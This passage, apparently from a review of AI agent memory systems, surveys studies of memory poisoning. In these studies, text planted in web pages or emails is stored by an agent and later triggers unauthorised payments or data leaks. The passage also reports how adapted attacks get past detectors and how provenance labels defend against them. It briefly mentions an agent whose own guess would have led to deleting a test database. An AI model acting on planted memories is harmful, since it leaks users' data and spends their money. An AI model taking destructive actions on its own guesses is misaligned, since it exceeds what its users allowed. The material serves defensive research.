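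A background process builds three stores from the user's conversations and files: a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of documents about lasting facts. When a request needs memory, three searches run in parallel, one in each store. A rule called the citation lock allows the answer to cite only items that the searching model opened, and every claim needs support from at least one cited item. If the model cannot meet both conditions, it must abstain.

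Zhu and Wu go too far in concluding that fabrication is "structurally excluded". The software can guarantee that the model opened every item it cites, but not that the item supports the claim or is true.

The system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, compared with earlier bests of 94.87% from Mastra and 92.50% from Mem0. The lead on LongMemEval is about four questions out of 500, from a single run and with different test set-ups, so it is not a clear win. Zhu and Wu did not test the system without its provenance records, so the contribution of the links is unknown. Neither benchmark tests whether links prevent wrong actions. Nakayashiki's agents had correct links to the evidence but mostly opened the wrong ones.

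### Text planted by an outsider

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and some of that text may be intended to manipulate it. If a memory writer stores such text, it can affect the agent's work long after the original page is gone. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, studied sleeper attacks, in which the planted text does no harm at first and takes effect during a later, innocent request. They tested seven models with simulated tools on 1,896 cases, with harms such as unauthorised payments and leaks of private data. Attacks through the agent's memory succeeded in about 35% of cases, compared with about 8% for attacks that had to work within a single request. The success rate for memory attacks ranged from 8% with Qwen3.5-Flash to 73% with Gemini 3 Flash. A model that resists manipulation while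 reading a page may therefore still act on the same text when it returns as a memory.

An attack that fails at first can also succeed later. With Qwen3.5-Plus, hidden instructions took effect in 41% of the cases where the agent had stored them in memory, and in 86% after one more innocent request in a new session.

Defences that look for suspicious text help only partly. The best of three that Li and colleagues tested was a model that checked both tool outputs and proposed changes to memory. It reduced the attacks' success rate on four models from 31.8% to 16.4%. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four existing detectors. The strongest caught 84% of planted texts that contained explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Defences written into the agent's instructions can fail when the attacker adapts. In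 *Hidden in Memory* (2026), adapted attacks raised the rate at which planted text entered Kimi K2.6's memory from 6.2% to 64.6%.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes judging a memory by its origin rather than its wording. The harness labels each item by the channel it arrived through. Anything derived from an untrusted item, including the agent's own summary of it, is also labeled untrusted. If a payment, a change of settings or a data transfer depends on an untrusted item, the harness requires confirmation from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user.

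The table shows how often attacks succeeded across eight models. The right-hand column covers attacks in which rewriting, repetition or a trusted tool had obscured where the text came from.

| What the defence relies on | Origin visible | Origin obscured |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| The content of the memory | 0% | 68% |
| A record of what the memory was derived from | 0% | 47% |
| Permissions that assume a clean memory | 84% | 68% |
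| A permanent label for the origin | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are largely expected, because the rule blocks exactly the actions that count as successful attacks. The rule also allowed every legitimate action that had independent confirmation, which is more informative. With Mem0, it reduced attack success from 50% to 0%, and the agent could still carry out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the defence.

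The method depends on correct labels, and planted text can still bias an answer that involves no action. The harness would also have allowed the deletion of the test database, because the note came from the agent's own guess and not from an outsider.

### Does a separate memory model help?

A separate memory model can have fewer tools than the main agent. As of spring 2026, Claude Code's extractor could write only in the memory directory, so a malicious page could make it save a bad note but not send an email. The memory model can also check memories before they are saved, as in ConsistencyGate, and rewriting removes some planted text. *MemPoison* (2026) found that stores of extracted facts were less vulnerable than stores of unaltered text.

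Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how far a single planted passage spreads. The agent met the passage in its first session and then worked through a series of further tasks. The last column uses passages that another model had adapted to each memory system:

| Memory system | Passage stored | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, adapted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
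| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 21.0% | 44.0% |

Mem0 often left the passage out when it extracted facts. Graphiti stored it almost every time, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often omitted the passage. Both systems gave some protection by losing information, which is normally a fault in a memory system. An attacker who knows the system can overcome part of this protection, as Mem0's last figure shows.

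A memory model has to read the same untrusted text as the main agent, and anything it repeats from a web page no longer looks like it came from one. Kwon's results suggest that agents will act on a memory if it sounds certain, and some reminders in Meta's study stated guesses too confidently. Bui found that reminders worked better when they looked like messages from the user, so a planted memory in that form would presumably work better too.

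Surfacing memories automatically also means that the agent no longer decides whether to look for them. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes's harness adds stored memories to the prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to search for them. Once a planted memory was in the store, it influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases with Hermes and 17.4% with OpenClaw. The two agents also differ in what they store, so automatic insertion may not explain the whole gap.

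A second model can also make errors harder to trace. Users can't find out why a misleading reminder appeared unless the product shows them something like the private status that Meta's memory model keeps.

None of these studies compares, on the same tasks, a separate memory model with an agent that writes its own notes. Yang and colleagues changed the main agent's model and the memory system's model together, so their results don't show the effect of each change separately. On present evidence, which model rewrites a memory probably matters less than whether the rewritten version keeps the labels showing where the memory came from and how uncertain it is.

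### What a memory service has to see

To extract facts from a conversation, a memory service has to read it. If the service runs in the cloud, names, addresses and passwords may end up in its logs and databases. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, reduce this exposure with a small model on the user's device:

1. The model finds sensitive details and replaces each with a placeholder that states its type, such as EMAIL_1.
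2. The memory service stores and searches text that contains only the placeholders.
3. The device puts the original values back into the answer before the user sees it.

The user can choose whether to hide everything that identifies a person, only more harmful details such as medical records, or only passwords and similar secrets. The table shows the accuracy of three memory systems on questions about past conversations, with all three levels hidden:

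| What the service receives | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Placeholders with a type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Placeholders without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Asterisks | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Typed placeholders lower performance by only about one percentage point, because the service can still detect that a user has changed an email address without receiving either address. Asterisks lower it far more, partly because the device cannot restore the missing values.

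The protection is incomplete. The best detection model scored 87% for recall on the researchers' own benchmark and 95% on more ordinary conversations. These scores are not leak rates, because they also count errors in a detail's type and level. Even so, some sensitive text will get through. The service still receives the rest of the conversation, including preferences and habits. Detection also has to be precise. When GPT-5.2 selected what to hide, Mem0's accuracy fell to 32.2%.

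### Inspecting and deleting memories

Some products make stored memories easy to inspect. Claude Code's notes are ordinary files that a user can open, correct or delete. Letta's Git history lets a user see when a sentence changed, for instance when "probably" disappeared. However, a deleted note remains in that history until someone removes it from there. Anthropic's Dreams lets a developer compare the old store with the new one.

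Deleting one note may not remove its content, because later notes can repeat it. In *MemoryDojo*, when A-MEM retrieved an adapted passage in a later session, the results included later copies or rewritten versions of it about 63% of the time. To remove every version, a memory system would need to link each note to the notes derived from it and keep those links through every consolidation.
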